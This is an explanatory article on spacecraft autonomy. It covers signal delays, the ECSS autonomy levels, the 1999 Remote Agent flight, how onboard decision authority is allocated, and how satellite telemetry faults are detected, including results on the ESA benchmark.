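# Autonomous spacecraft in use: satellites, station assistants and planetary explorers

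## What spacecraft autonomy is and why control from Earth falls short

Spacecraft autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to choose and carry out actions within set limits without waiting for a human command. A satellite that switches to a spare sensor while no ground station can reach it and a Mars rover that steers round a rock its drivers have never seen both have some autonomy. In ground-in-the-loop operation, by contrast, people on Earth must review or command each step before it happens. Nearly every mission combines the two. An operations team sends instructions for the hours or days ahead, and onboard software deals with what comes up in between. How much the software must handle depends mostly on the radio link.

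### Signal delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, 299,792 km per second, so the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* uses the same calculation for NASA's crewed Mars flights.

| Location of the spacecraft | Distance | One-way delay | Command and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, overhead | 500 km | 0.002 s | 0.003 s |
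| Low Earth orbit, on the horizon | about 2,570 km | 0.009 s | 0.017 s |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars, nearest | 56 million km | 3.1 min | 6.3 min |
| Mars, farthest | 402 million km | 22.4 min | 44.7 min |
| Saturn, nearest | about 1.2 billion km | 67 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Saturn, farthest | about 1.67 billion km | 93 min | 3 h 6 min |

The Mars distances, 35 and 250 million miles, come from NASA. NASA quotes delays of about 4 and 24 minutes for them, slightly longer than the times found by dividing the distances by the speed of light.

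With patience, an operator on Earth can work a machine on the Moon by remote control, but Mars is too far away for this. *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), gives the one-way signal delay during the Curiosity rover's landing as 13 minutes 48 seconds. At that distance, controllers would learn of a fault on ESA's Mars Express orbiter nearly 14 minutes after it happened, and an instant reply would take just as long to get back. *Communications System*, Northwestern University's guide to NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, notes that a correct remedy may therefore arrive too late to work.

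### Contact windows and data rates

A satellite 500 km up needs autonomy for a different reason, which is that it can exchange data with a ground station only during short contact windows. The small satellite used for the experiments in *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) circles at about 500 km once every 94 minutes. A station has a line of sight to it only while it is above the horizon. With an Earth radius of 6,371 km, the angle at the Earth's centre between the station and the satellite at the horizon is arccos(6,371 / 6,871), or 22 degrees. An overhead pass therefore covers 44 of the orbit's 360 degrees and lasts about 11.5 minutes. If hills or buildings limit the antenna to angles more than 10 degrees above the horizon, about 7 minutes remain. The Earth also turns beneath the orbit, so a station at middle latitudes has no contact during most of the day's fifteen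 or so orbits. An operator with one such station is out of contact for more than nine-tenths of the day. Extra stations and relay satellites reduce that time but add cost.

A distant probe stays in view of an antenna for hours, but few antennas are large enough to reach it. NASA commands the Perseverance rover on Mars through the Deep Space Network, a set of dishes 34 and 70 metres across in California, Australia and Spain that other missions also need. The link also degrades whenever the Sun is nearly in line with the spacecraft and the Earth.

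Low data rates also limit control from Earth. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that in May 1999 Deep Space 1 could receive about 1 kilobit per second and send about 4. The control program being tested was 4.7 megabytes after compression, so uploading it at 1 kilobit per second would take more than ten hours of uninterrupted transmission. Operators on such a link see only a small part of the data that the spacecraft's own computer can read directly.

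The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of ESA, national agencies and industry associations, accounts for these limits in its requirements. Its standard *Space segment operability* (2025) requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without ground contact for a number of days that each mission sets. For deep space, this is typically ten days plus the longest period when the Sun interrupts contact. The standard also rules out any design that needs the ground to react faster than a stated number of hours, even in an emergency.

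### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Automation follows fixed rules, so its decisions are made before launch. For example, a programmer may write a rule that switches off the camera if the battery voltage drops below a threshold. With autonomy, the software chooses among several permitted actions based on the spacecraft's current state. Machine learning is a way of producing software in which a training procedure fits the program's behaviour to data, instead of a programmer writing out the rules.

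A system can have learning or autonomy without the other. For example, a neural network that marks clouds in a photograph is learned, but it is not autonomous if its output has no effect on what the satellite does next. A planner that searches through constraints entered by an engineer is autonomous even without any learning.

The line between automation and autonomy is less clear. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) argue in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the Remote Agent, the program that took control of Deep Space 1 in 1999, behaved in a way "not qualitatively different" from ordinary attitude control, the function that keeps a spacecraft pointed. In both cases, software issues commands based on current conditions, and engineers can test it and predict its behaviour within bounds. This is true, but a planner can also put together a sequence of commands that nobody has read or tried,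 which a threshold rule cannot do. Nayak and colleagues list this among the perceived risks they had to address.

Most spacecraft autonomy in use today does not involve machine learning. Lupu and colleagues write that spacecraft have historically relied on classical algorithms because they lacked computing power. Their table of flown missions with onboard AI has fourteen entries from 1998 to early 2025, and the oldest, the Remote Agent, had no learned component. The table is based on public information and is surely incomplete, but even several times as many missions would be few compared with the thousands of satellites in orbit. By contrast, hand-written checks are a general requirement under ECSS. Spacecraft must monitor essential measurements against limits onboard and reach a predictable final configuration after every automatic response to a failure. Machine learning may be becoming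 more common. Lupu and colleagues trained an image-analysis network aboard their satellite in August 2025 and also used such a network to turn the satellite towards the Moon.

### The ECSS levels of autonomy

ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out normal mission operations. It does not assign missions to these levels, so the examples below were matched to them using its descriptions.

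| Level | What happens on board | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | People control the spacecraft in real time; stored commands serve safety only | An operator turns on an instrument during a pass, and a stored command turns it off if the link drops |
| E2 | The spacecraft executes a schedule that people prepared | The time-ordered command sequences that Nayak and colleagues describe as normal practice in 1999 |
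| E3 | Events on board start or change operations | Detection of separation from the launch rocket starts an automatic sequence |
| E4 | Software plans, and replans, to reach goals that people set | The Remote Agent schedules engine thrust and photographs from a short list of goals |

ECSS defines onboard autonomy as managing operations without ground intervention for a given period. By that definition, a spacecraft at level E2 is autonomous even though it only follows a timetable. Under a narrower definition that requires the spacecraft to make choices, autonomy begins somewhere in level E3.

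The levels apply only to normal operations. ECSS treats failure handling separately, so a satellite that always follows its timetable may still carry elaborate software for emergencies. A spacecraft can also change levels. For example, operators could give the Remote Agent a conventional command sequence, a plan made on the ground, or only goals.

### Telemetry, fault protection, safe mode and shadow mode

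Telemetry is the set of measurements that a spacecraft records of its own state, such as temperatures, voltages and switch positions, and sends to Earth. ECSS uses the word more broadly, for all data generated on board, including scientific results, and calls measurements of the spacecraft's health "engineering telemetry".

Fault protection is onboard software that detects failures, isolates their cause and responds. ECSS calls for handling each failure at the lowest level that can manage it, for instance by repeating a message on a data line. A failure that one level cannot handle passes to the next, and the last level is the team on the ground.

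Safe mode is a minimal state in which a spacecraft keeps its power, temperature and communication secure while it waits for help. Under the ECSS standard, the spacecraft may enter safe mode on its own, but people must direct the recovery, which takes time. Deep Space 1 fell into such a state on 6 May 1999, and its team needed about a week to restore it fully.

Shadow mode means running new software on live data without acting on its decisions, so that engineers can compare them with what the working system did. Bernard and colleagues did something close to this with the Remote Agent, running an identical copy of its planner on the ground with live telemetry, largely to reassure mission staff who had never worked with a planner.

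### Why flight computers are slow

Deep Space 1 flew in 1998 with a 20 MHz processor and 128 megabytes of memory. Lupu and colleagues report that the primary flight computer on Perseverance, launched in 2020, has a radiation-hardened 200 MHz processor and 256 megabytes of memory. An ordinary phone that year had several processor cores running at around 2,000 MHz and several gigabytes of memory.

Spacecraft computers lag behind those on Earth mainly because of radiation. Charged particles can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, called a bit flip, and over the years they degrade the transistors. Manufacturers harden chips with larger and older transistor designs, duplicate circuits and special production steps, but these measures make the chips slower. Hardened chips have few customers, so new designs are rare. Each takes years to qualify, and missions choose their computers long before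 launch. A faster chip would also use more of a spacecraft's limited energy. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) contrasts the constraints of space, including limited energy, with the assumptions behind AI built for use on Earth. Some projects accept the radiation risk and fly commercial parts, as NASA did with the phone processor in its Mars helicopter.

### The Remote Agent experiment of 1999

The Deep Space 1 probe tested twelve new technologies, including an ion engine and the Remote Agent, a program that NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed together. The program controlled the engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude-control functions and several power switches. The probe's conventional fault protection kept running underneath, and either it or ground controllers could shut the experiment off with a single command.

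Its goals took up two lines: fix the spacecraft's position for an hour every day, and run the engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard and colleagues describe how the program turned these goals into commands. A planner determined from its model of the spacecraft that position-fixing required photographs of asteroids. It queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids, scheduled the photographs and added the turns needed to point the camera. A second component, the Executive, broke each task down into commands and monitored the results. A third, Livingstone, searched its model of the hardware for a combination of working and failed parts consistent with the commands and sensor readings. When it identified a failure, it used the same model to look for a repair.

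The team simulated failures by feeding the program false readings. In one case, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The Executive was to try repeatedly to turn it off, and then the planner would produce a new plan that left the camera on. In another, a unit on the data line stopped responding and needed a reset. In a third, a thruster valve was stuck closed. The error in the spacecraft's attitude showed only that one of two valves had failed, but changing the control mode would fix the problem whichever valve it was.

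The Remote Agent took over on 17 May 1999. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* puts the spacecraft nearly 120 million km from Earth at the time, a distance that a signal takes 6.7 minutes to cover. The planner's first search went differently than in rehearsals, which alarmed the team until they found that the asteroid list on board differed from the copy on the ground. The plan was sound, and the camera fault and the replanning went as intended.

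The engine was due to stop the next morning but kept running. Plan execution had frozen, though the spacecraft was healthy. The team queried the Executive with low-level commands and then ended the run, with about 70% of the objectives met.

Two processes in the Executive had each been waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was a missing critical section, a stretch of code that no other process may interrupt. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the same pattern in another part of the program. A monitoring process checks for changes, finds none and goes to sleep. If a change occurs between the check and the sleep, the wake-up signal arrives before the process is asleep, and the process misses it.

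They had found that instance in 1997, two years before the flight, by model checking with SPIN, a tool that examines every order in which simultaneous steps can occur in a simplified model of the code. More than 300 hours of system-level testing never triggered the version that occurred in flight. This is strong evidence that ordinary testing can miss timing errors, but the evidence that model checking would have saved the experiment is weaker. The analysis before flight covered a different part of the code, and reducing some 3,000 lines of program to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks. After the flight, the same group found the error quickly without help from the Remote Agent's own debugging team, but by then it knew that an error existed.

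The developers quickly prepared a correction, but the project rejected it as insufficiently tested. Instead, the team designed and rehearsed a new six-hour run overnight and flew it on 21 May without fixing the error, which they judged very unlikely to recur. They also had a contingency procedure ready. The run completed the remaining 30% of the objectives, and JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reported success. A message lost during this second run left the program with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but this caused no harm.

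The planning and diagnosis had worked. The fault was in code that coordinated simultaneous processes, which is also common in software without AI. Bernard and colleagues concede that their formal tests concentrated on the models of the spacecraft and exercised the underlying software only as a side effect. Little more than a day of flight with simulated faults is also weak evidence of reliability over years of service. Later missions have mostly used onboard AI for other work. Of the thirteen listed after the Remote Agent in the table by Lupu and colleagues, most analyse images or other measurements, and only the entry for CogniSAT-6, a satellite launched in 2024, mentions control.

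## Deciding what a spacecraft may do alone

A mission team sets permissions function by function. The same satellite may be free to restart its own radio and forbidden to fire its engine. For any given fault or event, five questions settle most of the matter:

1. How soon does harm follow? The clock runs from the fault to the point after which no command can repair the damage.
2. How soon can people act? This includes the wait for contact, the signal's travel in both directions and the time the team needs to decide.
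3. Can anyone undo the action? An operator can turn a camera back on, but nobody can put fuel back in the tank.
4. What can the spacecraft sense? Its readings must distinguish the situation that calls for the action from harmless ones that look similar.
5. What happens if it does nothing? A parked rover stays where it is, while a lander in mid-descent hits the ground.

If people can act with time to spare before the harm occurs, they can make the decision themselves. Otherwise the team looks for a holding action, a reversible step that keeps the spacecraft safe until people can act. Entering safe mode is the standard example. The spacecraft needs authority to do something irreversible only when no holding action exists. Its sensing matters most in that case, because nobody can catch a mistake.

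### The time budget

Suppose a fault occurs just after a contact window closes. The next window opens in 12 hours, a signal takes 20 minutes each way, and the team needs one hour to decide. The ground's first correction arrives after:

12 h (wait) + 20 min (signal to Earth) + 1 h (decision) + 20 min (signal back) = 13 h 40 min

This assumes the new window stays open for at least 1 hour 40 minutes. If it closes sooner, the correction has to wait for the window after that. Slow links also add time, because the team cannot begin to decide until it has the data it needs.

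The table compares this delay with four events. The battery figures are invented for illustration.

| Event | Time until harm | Holding action | What the spacecraft must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on Mars | About 7 minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground | None | Everything until touchdown |
| Wheel slipping in sand | Minutes, if the rover keeps driving | Stop | Stop, then wait for a new route |
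| Battery that will be empty in 10 hours | 10 hours | Turn off non-essential equipment | Turn it off, then wait for a diagnosis |
| Battery losing 1% of its capacity a month | Months | None needed | Report the measurements |

Better ground coverage would not help during the landing, because the signals alone would take 40 minutes even with unbroken contact and an instant decision. The rover is easier to deal with because it loses only time by stopping, in this case a little over half a Martian day. Working the wheel free is riskier, since a wrong move could bury it deeper, but people have time to study the images before they choose a move.

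The spacecraft needs different permissions in the two battery cases, although the same component is failing. With 10 hours of charge left, help would come 3 hours 40 minutes after the battery ran out. If the spacecraft halves its power use, the charge lasts 20 hours, which is long enough for the team to take over. Much of the autonomy in fault protection is meant to give the team more time in this way, and it requires no diagnosis of the fault.

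### Recommending, deciding and executing

If software is allowed only to recommend, it proposes an action and a person chooses. If it is allowed to decide, its choice stands, but something else may still have to approve the action before it is carried out. If it is allowed to execute, it sends the commands to the hardware. A spacecraft that follows a timetable from Earth executes commands without deciding anything.

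An experiment on CAPSTONE, a small lunar orbiter, kept these permissions separate. Advanced Space, which operates the orbiter, had an onboard neural network design a manoeuvre and a separate program, the Safety Check, validate it. The first attempt failed because of an incorrect file path, but it showed that the software handled such an error without trouble. The second attempt demonstrated design and validation, neither of which requires permission to fire an engine.

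The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) went further by uploading a neural network to a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, and letting it control the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. AFRL reports that the network steered precisely and avoided hazardous conditions. The test provides a flight result for autonomous execution, but only over a short period and for one function. Controlling orientation is also a lower-risk place to start, because a satellite that turns the wrong way can usually turn back.

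### Approving each action or approving in advance

People can approve actions one at a time or approve a class of actions beforehand, within limits. In the example above, approving each action takes 13 hours 40 minutes. Approval in advance adds no delay when the spacecraft needs to act, but the team has to foresee the situation and write down what the spacecraft may do, under which conditions, how often and until when. For example, a team might let a spacecraft turn off any instrument when the battery falls below 40%, but never the heater that protects the fuel lines. Similarly, satellite operators who let a spacecraft dodge debris set a probability of collision above which it may do so.

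*Beyond Do No Harm*, published by Kratos, a company that sells satellite ground systems, argues that machines acting alone do have human approval, because people gave it earlier. On its account, the useful question is what authority people granted and under what constraints. That is right, but advance approval is only as good as the foresight behind it. *Decisions without deciders*, in The Space Review, warns that software now acts within milliseconds on rules that people wrote months before, and that no accountable person can reconstruct the decision in time. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion piece on military satellites in The Space Review, proposes a partial remedy. The spacecraft would keep an unalterable record of every decision it makes while out of contact, and the chain of command would audit the record once the link returns. Such an audit can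 improve the next set of limits, but it cannot reverse an action.

In a third arrangement, people are "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", meaning that they supervise and can step in. In The Vanguard USA's *In Orbit Aerospace pivots to onboard spacecraft autonomy*, the chief technology officer of In Orbit, a Californian start-up, gives this as the company's goal. Supervisors can veto an action only if the time budget lets them object before it happens. In the example, a spacecraft would have to announce an action at the start of a contact window and then wait at least 1 hour 40 minutes for an objection. If it acts sooner, the supervisors can only review what it has done.

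### With a crew on board

On a space station, people can act in seconds. If a free-flyer, a small robot that propels itself through the cabin, drifts towards an instrument panel, a nearby astronaut can see the whole situation, including what the robot's cameras miss, and take hold of it. Stopping and waiting is therefore a good response to almost any doubt, and the robot needs little authority to do anything else.

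Stanford University (2025) describes a test of AI-based motion planning on Astrobee, a NASA free-flyer on the International Space Station. The astronauts only set up the test and cleaned up afterward. In between, a researcher spent four hours sending instructions to operators at NASA's Ames Research Center, who relayed them to the robot. This arrangement saved scarce crew time and kept people available to step in, but it would not work for a robot alone near Mars.

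A moving robot can also strike a crew member before anyone reacts, so it needs permission to stop by itself even when astronauts are a metre away. A sleeping crew can't respond quickly either.

### AstroForge's plan

AstroForge, a US company founded in 2022 to mine metals from near-Earth asteroids, wants a spacecraft to make every decision in a mission itself. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) and Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* describe the plan. AstroForge's own AI model, Solo, monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and chooses what the spacecraft should do next. It sits above the company's conventional flight software, which is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same outputs. For instance, Solo might choose to point the solar panels at the Sun, and the flight software would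 calculate and perform the turn.

Solo is to make its first flight on DeepSpace-2, a 200 kg spacecraft. AstroForge intends to send the spacecraft to one of about 28 candidate metallic asteroids to photograph it and possibly land. On this mission, Solo will run in shadow mode, proposing decisions while engineers stay in control.

Solo is to take over on Autonomy-1, which AstroForge plans to launch in 2027 on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. From separation onwards, the spacecraft would send data home and operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun, without any commands from Earth. AstroForge could fly such a mission with or without a command receiver on board, but engineers could intervene in an emergency only if the spacecraft had one.

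ISS Tracker's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft* reports that AstroForge finished assembly in June 2026, with environmental tests still to come, and expected to launch late that year alongside IM-3, a lunar lander from Intuitive Machines. That date had slipped by November 2026, when both Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* and Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* reported that Intuitive Machines was aiming to launch IM-3 in March or April 2027. DeepSpace-2 was therefore still on the ground in mid-November, and Solo had no flight results. If Autonomy-1 keeps to 2027, AstroForge will have at most about nine months of shadow-mode data before it gives Solo control. Those data will show how often Solo's proposals match the engineers' choices, but not where a long series of Solo's own decisions would have led.

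The company has little flight experience. After its first satellite, Brokkr-1, launched in April 2023, the company took 20 days to secure a signal, according to Payload's *AstroForge Provides an Update on its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission*, and then had trouble deploying the solar panels. Its second spacecraft, Odin, failed in February 2025. An advocate of autonomy could fairly argue that a satellite out of contact for 20 days needs to operate on its own, though a sceptic could reply that engineers will have no way to free a stuck panel if Autonomy-1 has no receiver.

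AstroForge also says that Autonomy-1 will be the first mission to do everything after separation without a command. The claim is doubtful if taken literally, because Sputnik 1, launched in 1957, had a transmitter but no command receiver. A mission that makes its own choices throughout would still be new.

The conventional software on DeepSpace-2 gives people a much larger role. Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge* describes two radiation-hardened microcontrollers that manage power, heat and the radios, and two faster commercial computers that handle navigation, cameras and propulsion. When power runs very low, the spacecraft turns off everything except what it needs to communicate and survive. Once it has recharged, it enters safe mode and points itself at the Sun. It is designed to keep its radios working so that operators can diagnose the problem and send a command to fix it. The ECSS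 standard also relies on this last resort, which a spacecraft without a receiver would lack.

### The dispute over full onboard authority

The best case for letting spacecraft make their own decisions concerns missions to the outer Solar System. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, note that NASA explored Mars step by step over 22 missions, each building on the last. The same approach would take centuries at Saturn's moons, because each flight there takes about ten years. They propose single missions that adapt to whatever they find, using hardware that software can reconfigure. Such a spacecraft has far more possible states than a ground team can manage over a slow and intermittent link, so it must choose its own configuration and observations.

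One of their concepts is a flyby of Neptune and its moon Triton, and the time budget for that mission fully supports their argument. Neptune is never closer to Earth than about 4.3 billion km, so a message to Earth and the reply take 8 hours to travel. With an hour added for the decision, a probe moving at 20 km per second would travel nearly 650,000 km before the reply arrived, almost twice the distance between Neptune and Triton. If an eruption appeared on Triton during the approach, only the probe could decide in time to observe it.

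The budget gives less support to Ono and colleagues' argument from surprise. They cite two cases. The asteroid Bennu turned out to be so rocky that the OSIRIS-REx mission replaced its planned laser navigation for touchdown with an experimental image-based method, and the first rock the Perseverance rover tried to sample crumbled to powder. In both cases the spacecraft could wait safely while people worked out what to do. These surprises are evidence for adaptable software, but they do not show that the spacecraft has to adapt it alone.

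A different argument, made by Halliwell (2026) in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, is that human operators will find growing constellations increasingly hard to manage. Suppose a solar storm upsets 100 satellites at once and five operators are on shift. If each decision takes an hour, the last satellite waits 20 hours, however short the signal delay. This is a strong reason to automate common responses but a weaker reason to give software open-ended authority, because satellites with the same fault can all use the same pre-approved response.

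When a satellite in geosynchronous orbit needs a response from the ground, the slow steps are analysis and approval. At an altitude of about 36,000 km, a signal takes only 0.12 seconds each way. The Space Review's opinion piece advocating autonomy instead blames a "massive light-time delay" for the ground's inability to respond to a hypothetical attack on an early-warning satellite in that orbit. Its argument about jamming is stronger, because jamming can cut contact for as long as it lasts. Re-entry can also cut contact. The Vanguard USA explains that hot plasma around a returning vehicle can block its radio just when one side may be overheating. In Orbit began developing its autonomy software for that blackout and plans to fly it in shadow mode in early 2027.

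Camp (2026), by contrast, argues in *Space tech* that AI models process large amounts of data well but struggle with unprecedented events, which are frequent in space and can destroy a spacecraft or kill people. Camp would therefore have AI do the heavy computation and human experts make the final decisions. The Remote Agent's flight supports this view, since people had to deal with the freeze. A ground team can also consult the engineers who built a part and test a fix on a copy before trying it on the original.

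The time budget supports Camp's view in the cases of the slow battery decline and the rover after it has stopped, because people have time to decide. During a landing, a jammed link or a flyby of Neptune, people can be the final decision-makers only by deciding beforehand. They choose the landing site, set the limits and give the order to begin. After that, the software has to handle any unprecedented event, even if it does so poorly.

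In the statement that Clubic quotes, AstroForge gives different reasons for full autonomy: limited communications, expensive ground stations and the need for specialised teams. AstroForge's *Ground Communications* adds that arranging to use NASA's Deep Space Network would have taken longer than Odin's whole development, so the company depends on commercial stations, few of which suit deep space. Signal delay hardly matters, because at 20 million km, the greatest distance Gialich gives for DeepSpace-2, a signal takes 67 seconds each way. With the same 12-hour wait and one-hour decision, the ground's correction would arrive after 13 hours 2 minutes, and with continuous contact after 1 hour 2 minutes. More antenna time would remove most of the delay, but it costs money. Full onboard authority may be cheaper, but AstroForge could save that money and still keep the receiver, by leaving Solo in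 charge and paying for a transmitting station only when something had gone wrong.

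## Detecting faults and keeping a satellite under control

Fault protection software has to determine from a stream of measurements whether to act, often within seconds and with no engineer watching. It usually does this in a fixed sequence of steps.

### One fault from first reading to recovery

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that a satellite uses to turn itself. Suppose the lubricant in one wheel is failing and friction is heating the bearing. The figures below are illustrative.

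1. Measurement. A sensor reads the bearing temperature once a second, and the computer stores the reading as telemetry. The normal range is 15 to 35 °C.
2. Limit check. The software compares each reading with a fixed upper limit of 60 °C.
3. Persistence count. A bit flip or electrical noise can produce one high reading, so the software acts only after three in a row.
4. Isolation of the cause. The bearing may be hot, or the thermometer may have failed. Friction makes the motor draw more current, so the software checks the current. If it is normal, the software stops using the thermometer and leaves the wheel alone.
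5. Response. If the current is high as well, the software stops the wheel and starts a spare.
6. Safe mode. If the spare also fails and the satellite drifts too far from its planned direction, the software turns off the instruments, points the solar panels at the Sun and waits.
7. Recovery from the ground. In the next contact window, the team downloads the stored readings, works out what happened and brings the satellite back into service step by step.

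The persistence count removes most false alarms and delays the response by only two seconds. If one reading in a thousand were wrong at random, a check without the count would raise about 86 false alarms a day on this one sensor. Three wrong readings in a row would occur by chance about once in 32 years. The count does not help with a thermometer stuck at 80 °C, because all its readings share the same error. Only the comparison with a different measurement in step 4 can reveal that fault.

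### What limits, models and learned detectors miss

Satellite operators still usually detect faults with fixed limits. According to *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024), they typically have software that raises an alarm when a reading leaves its permitted range or matches a known fault pattern. People find most subtler anomalies by hand, which is expensive and error-prone. Fixed limits are easy to test and explain, but they catch slow drifts late and miss values that are normal in general but wrong at that moment. For example, a battery temperature of 25 °C may be healthy in sunlight but a sign of trouble after half an hour in the Earth's shadow.

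The Remote Agent's Livingstone component diagnoses faults using a model of the spacecraft. This method can detect that a wheel has failed to speed up on command even when every reading is within limits, and it can identify the likely cause. It misses failures that engineers left out of the model, and it can raise false alarms as the hardware ages and the model no longer matches it.

A learned detector learns normal behaviour from past telemetry. One common type forecasts each measurement and raises an alarm when the actual value is too far from the forecast. This can reveal odd combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for. But the detector may flag a planned manoeuvre because it is rare, or treat a fault as normal because it was already present in the training data. It also tends to detect unusual behaviour without identifying the failed part, so it can replace steps 2 and 3 of the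 sequence more easily than step 4.

### False-alarm arithmetic

A detector that is almost always right can still bury its operators in false alarms. Take a spacecraft with 2,500 channels, about as many as AstroForge's Solo model is to monitor, and read each channel once a minute:

2,500 channels × 1,440 minutes = 3.6 million readings a day

With one false alarm per million readings, operators get 3.6 false alarms a day, or about 1,300 a year. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, cite a study of seven spacecraft that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies in over a decade, which is fewer than three per spacecraft per year. Even if the detector caught every one, only about one alarm in 460 would concern a critical anomaly. Some of the other alarms would point to lesser anomalies that also deserve attention, but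 an operator could easily learn to ignore the alarms.

To raise only one false alarm a week, the detector would have to be wrong just once in 25 million readings. A company with 100 such satellites and the original error rate would get 360 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they would take 60 hours of work a day.

Real errors tend to come in bursts, so it is useful to group detections. On the advice of satellite operations centres, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart into one event (*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, 2026). Even if false alarms arrived at random, this rule would reduce 3.6 a day to about 1.5. However, a real fault could be grouped with a false alarm.

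### The European Space Agency benchmark

For years, researchers had too little real telemetry to compare detectors fairly. Kotowski's team, which included ESA operations staff, released labelled data from three ESA missions and built a public benchmark on two of them. Mission 1 covers 14 years and 76 channels, 58 of which detectors must monitor. It contains 118 anomalies and 78 rare but normal events, such as commanded resets and calibrations. Mission 2 covers 3.5 years and 100 channels, 47 of them monitored, with 31 anomalies and 613 rare normal events. Each mission has more than 700 million data points. The team disguised the channel names and dates so that nobody can use knowledge of the particular spacecraft.

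The main score counts events instead of single readings. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that overlap a labelled event, and recall (R) is the share of labelled events that an alarm overlaps. The score combines them with more weight on precision, because false alarms cost operators time:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The benchmark's score gives precision more weight than recall. A detector with a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424 scores 0.786, but would score only 0.479 if the two values were exchanged. The benchmark also lowers the precision of any method that flags a lot of normal time, because otherwise one endless alarm would overlap every event and never count as false.

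| Method | Test data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom, a forecasting network, adapted by Kotowski and colleagues | Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| The same | Mission 1, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Windowed isolation forest, from the same study | Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Five-standard-deviation rule, from the same study | Mission 2, all channels | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |
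| Monthly retraining, by Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 1, all channels | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.700 |
| The same | Mission 2, all channels | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.698 |

The original results were best on small groups of channels. On all the channels of Mission 1, Telemanom's precision fell to 0.050, so nearly all its alarms were false. Kotowski and colleagues explain that every extra channel adds chances for error and that a false detection in one channel often spreads to others. The high score of 0.949 for Mission 2 comes from 11 channels that contain mainly rare normal events with large, sudden jumps. An isolation forest finds such jumps easily because it looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Detecting a commanded manoeuvre is of little use to the operator who ordered it, and no method could accurately identify the nine real anomalies in the Mission 2 test.

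Alcarria and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, is much better on the full sets of channels. It trains on one month of telemetry, is tested on the next and then moves forward, so it could start work in a mission's second month. For the steadier Mission 1, a small neural network learns to reproduce normal sequences, and large reproduction errors count as suspicious. For Mission 2, the method groups the data into operating states and looks for readings far from any of them. The alarm threshold adapts each month to the most extreme scores. Retraining for Mission 1 takes about 17 minutes a month on an ordinary processor.

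Its practical value is harder to judge. It missed 59% of the events in Mission 1, and in Mission 2 it flagged about 20% of normal time, or nearly five hours a day. An earlier industrial system had scored 0.424 on Mission 1 but 0.882 on Mission 2, so the new method improved on only one of them. The researchers also relied on hindsight. They chose a different type of detector for each mission after examining its complete data. When they resampled the telemetry, they kept short events from disappearing by using the event labels, which an operator wouldn't have for future faults. The new result also doesn't show that methods without labels are catching up with supervised ones, which train on labelled examples. The researchers describe the earlier scores of 0.786 and 0.949 as results of supervised learning, but Telemanom learns to forecast telemetry and an isolation forest needs no labels.

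Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, did train on labelled anomalies. Their best network, which learns which channels influence one another, scored 0.781 on all the channels of Mission 1, with a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.627. That would be the best result on the full set, but the score omits the benchmark's correction for flagging normal time. The same table gives an event accuracy of 0.977, which is impossible under the paper's own formula when recall is 0.627. The figures may therefore count time steps instead of events, and ranking them against the others would be unwise.

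Traoré and Kaul (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, found in early tests on the ESA benchmark that simple methods such as the isolation forest did better than more advanced ones.

### Learned detectors in operation

At least one learned detector is in routine use on the ground. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes Nostradamus, a monitoring system at the French space agency CNES, as operational. Nostradamus checks satellite health daily using one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around normal data and flag whatever falls outside it. There may well be others, since operators do not have to publish what they use.

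The public evidence on running fault detectors on board is mostly about feasibility. Goetze and colleagues shrank a forecasting network until it needed 59 kilobytes of working memory, 97% less than before, while its F0.5 score on the ESA data fell from 0.927 to 0.888. A typical CubeSat with 16 megabytes could spare that much, so memory is no longer a good reason to keep such detectors on the ground.

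The consequences of a false alarm are a better reason. On the ground, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time. If an onboard detector could trigger safe mode, the same alarm might stop the mission for days, and 3.6 false alarms a day would leave no time for useful work. A learned detector on board could more safely begin by marking telemetry for priority transmission, or by taking reversible steps such as turning off an instrument.

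### How attitude control works

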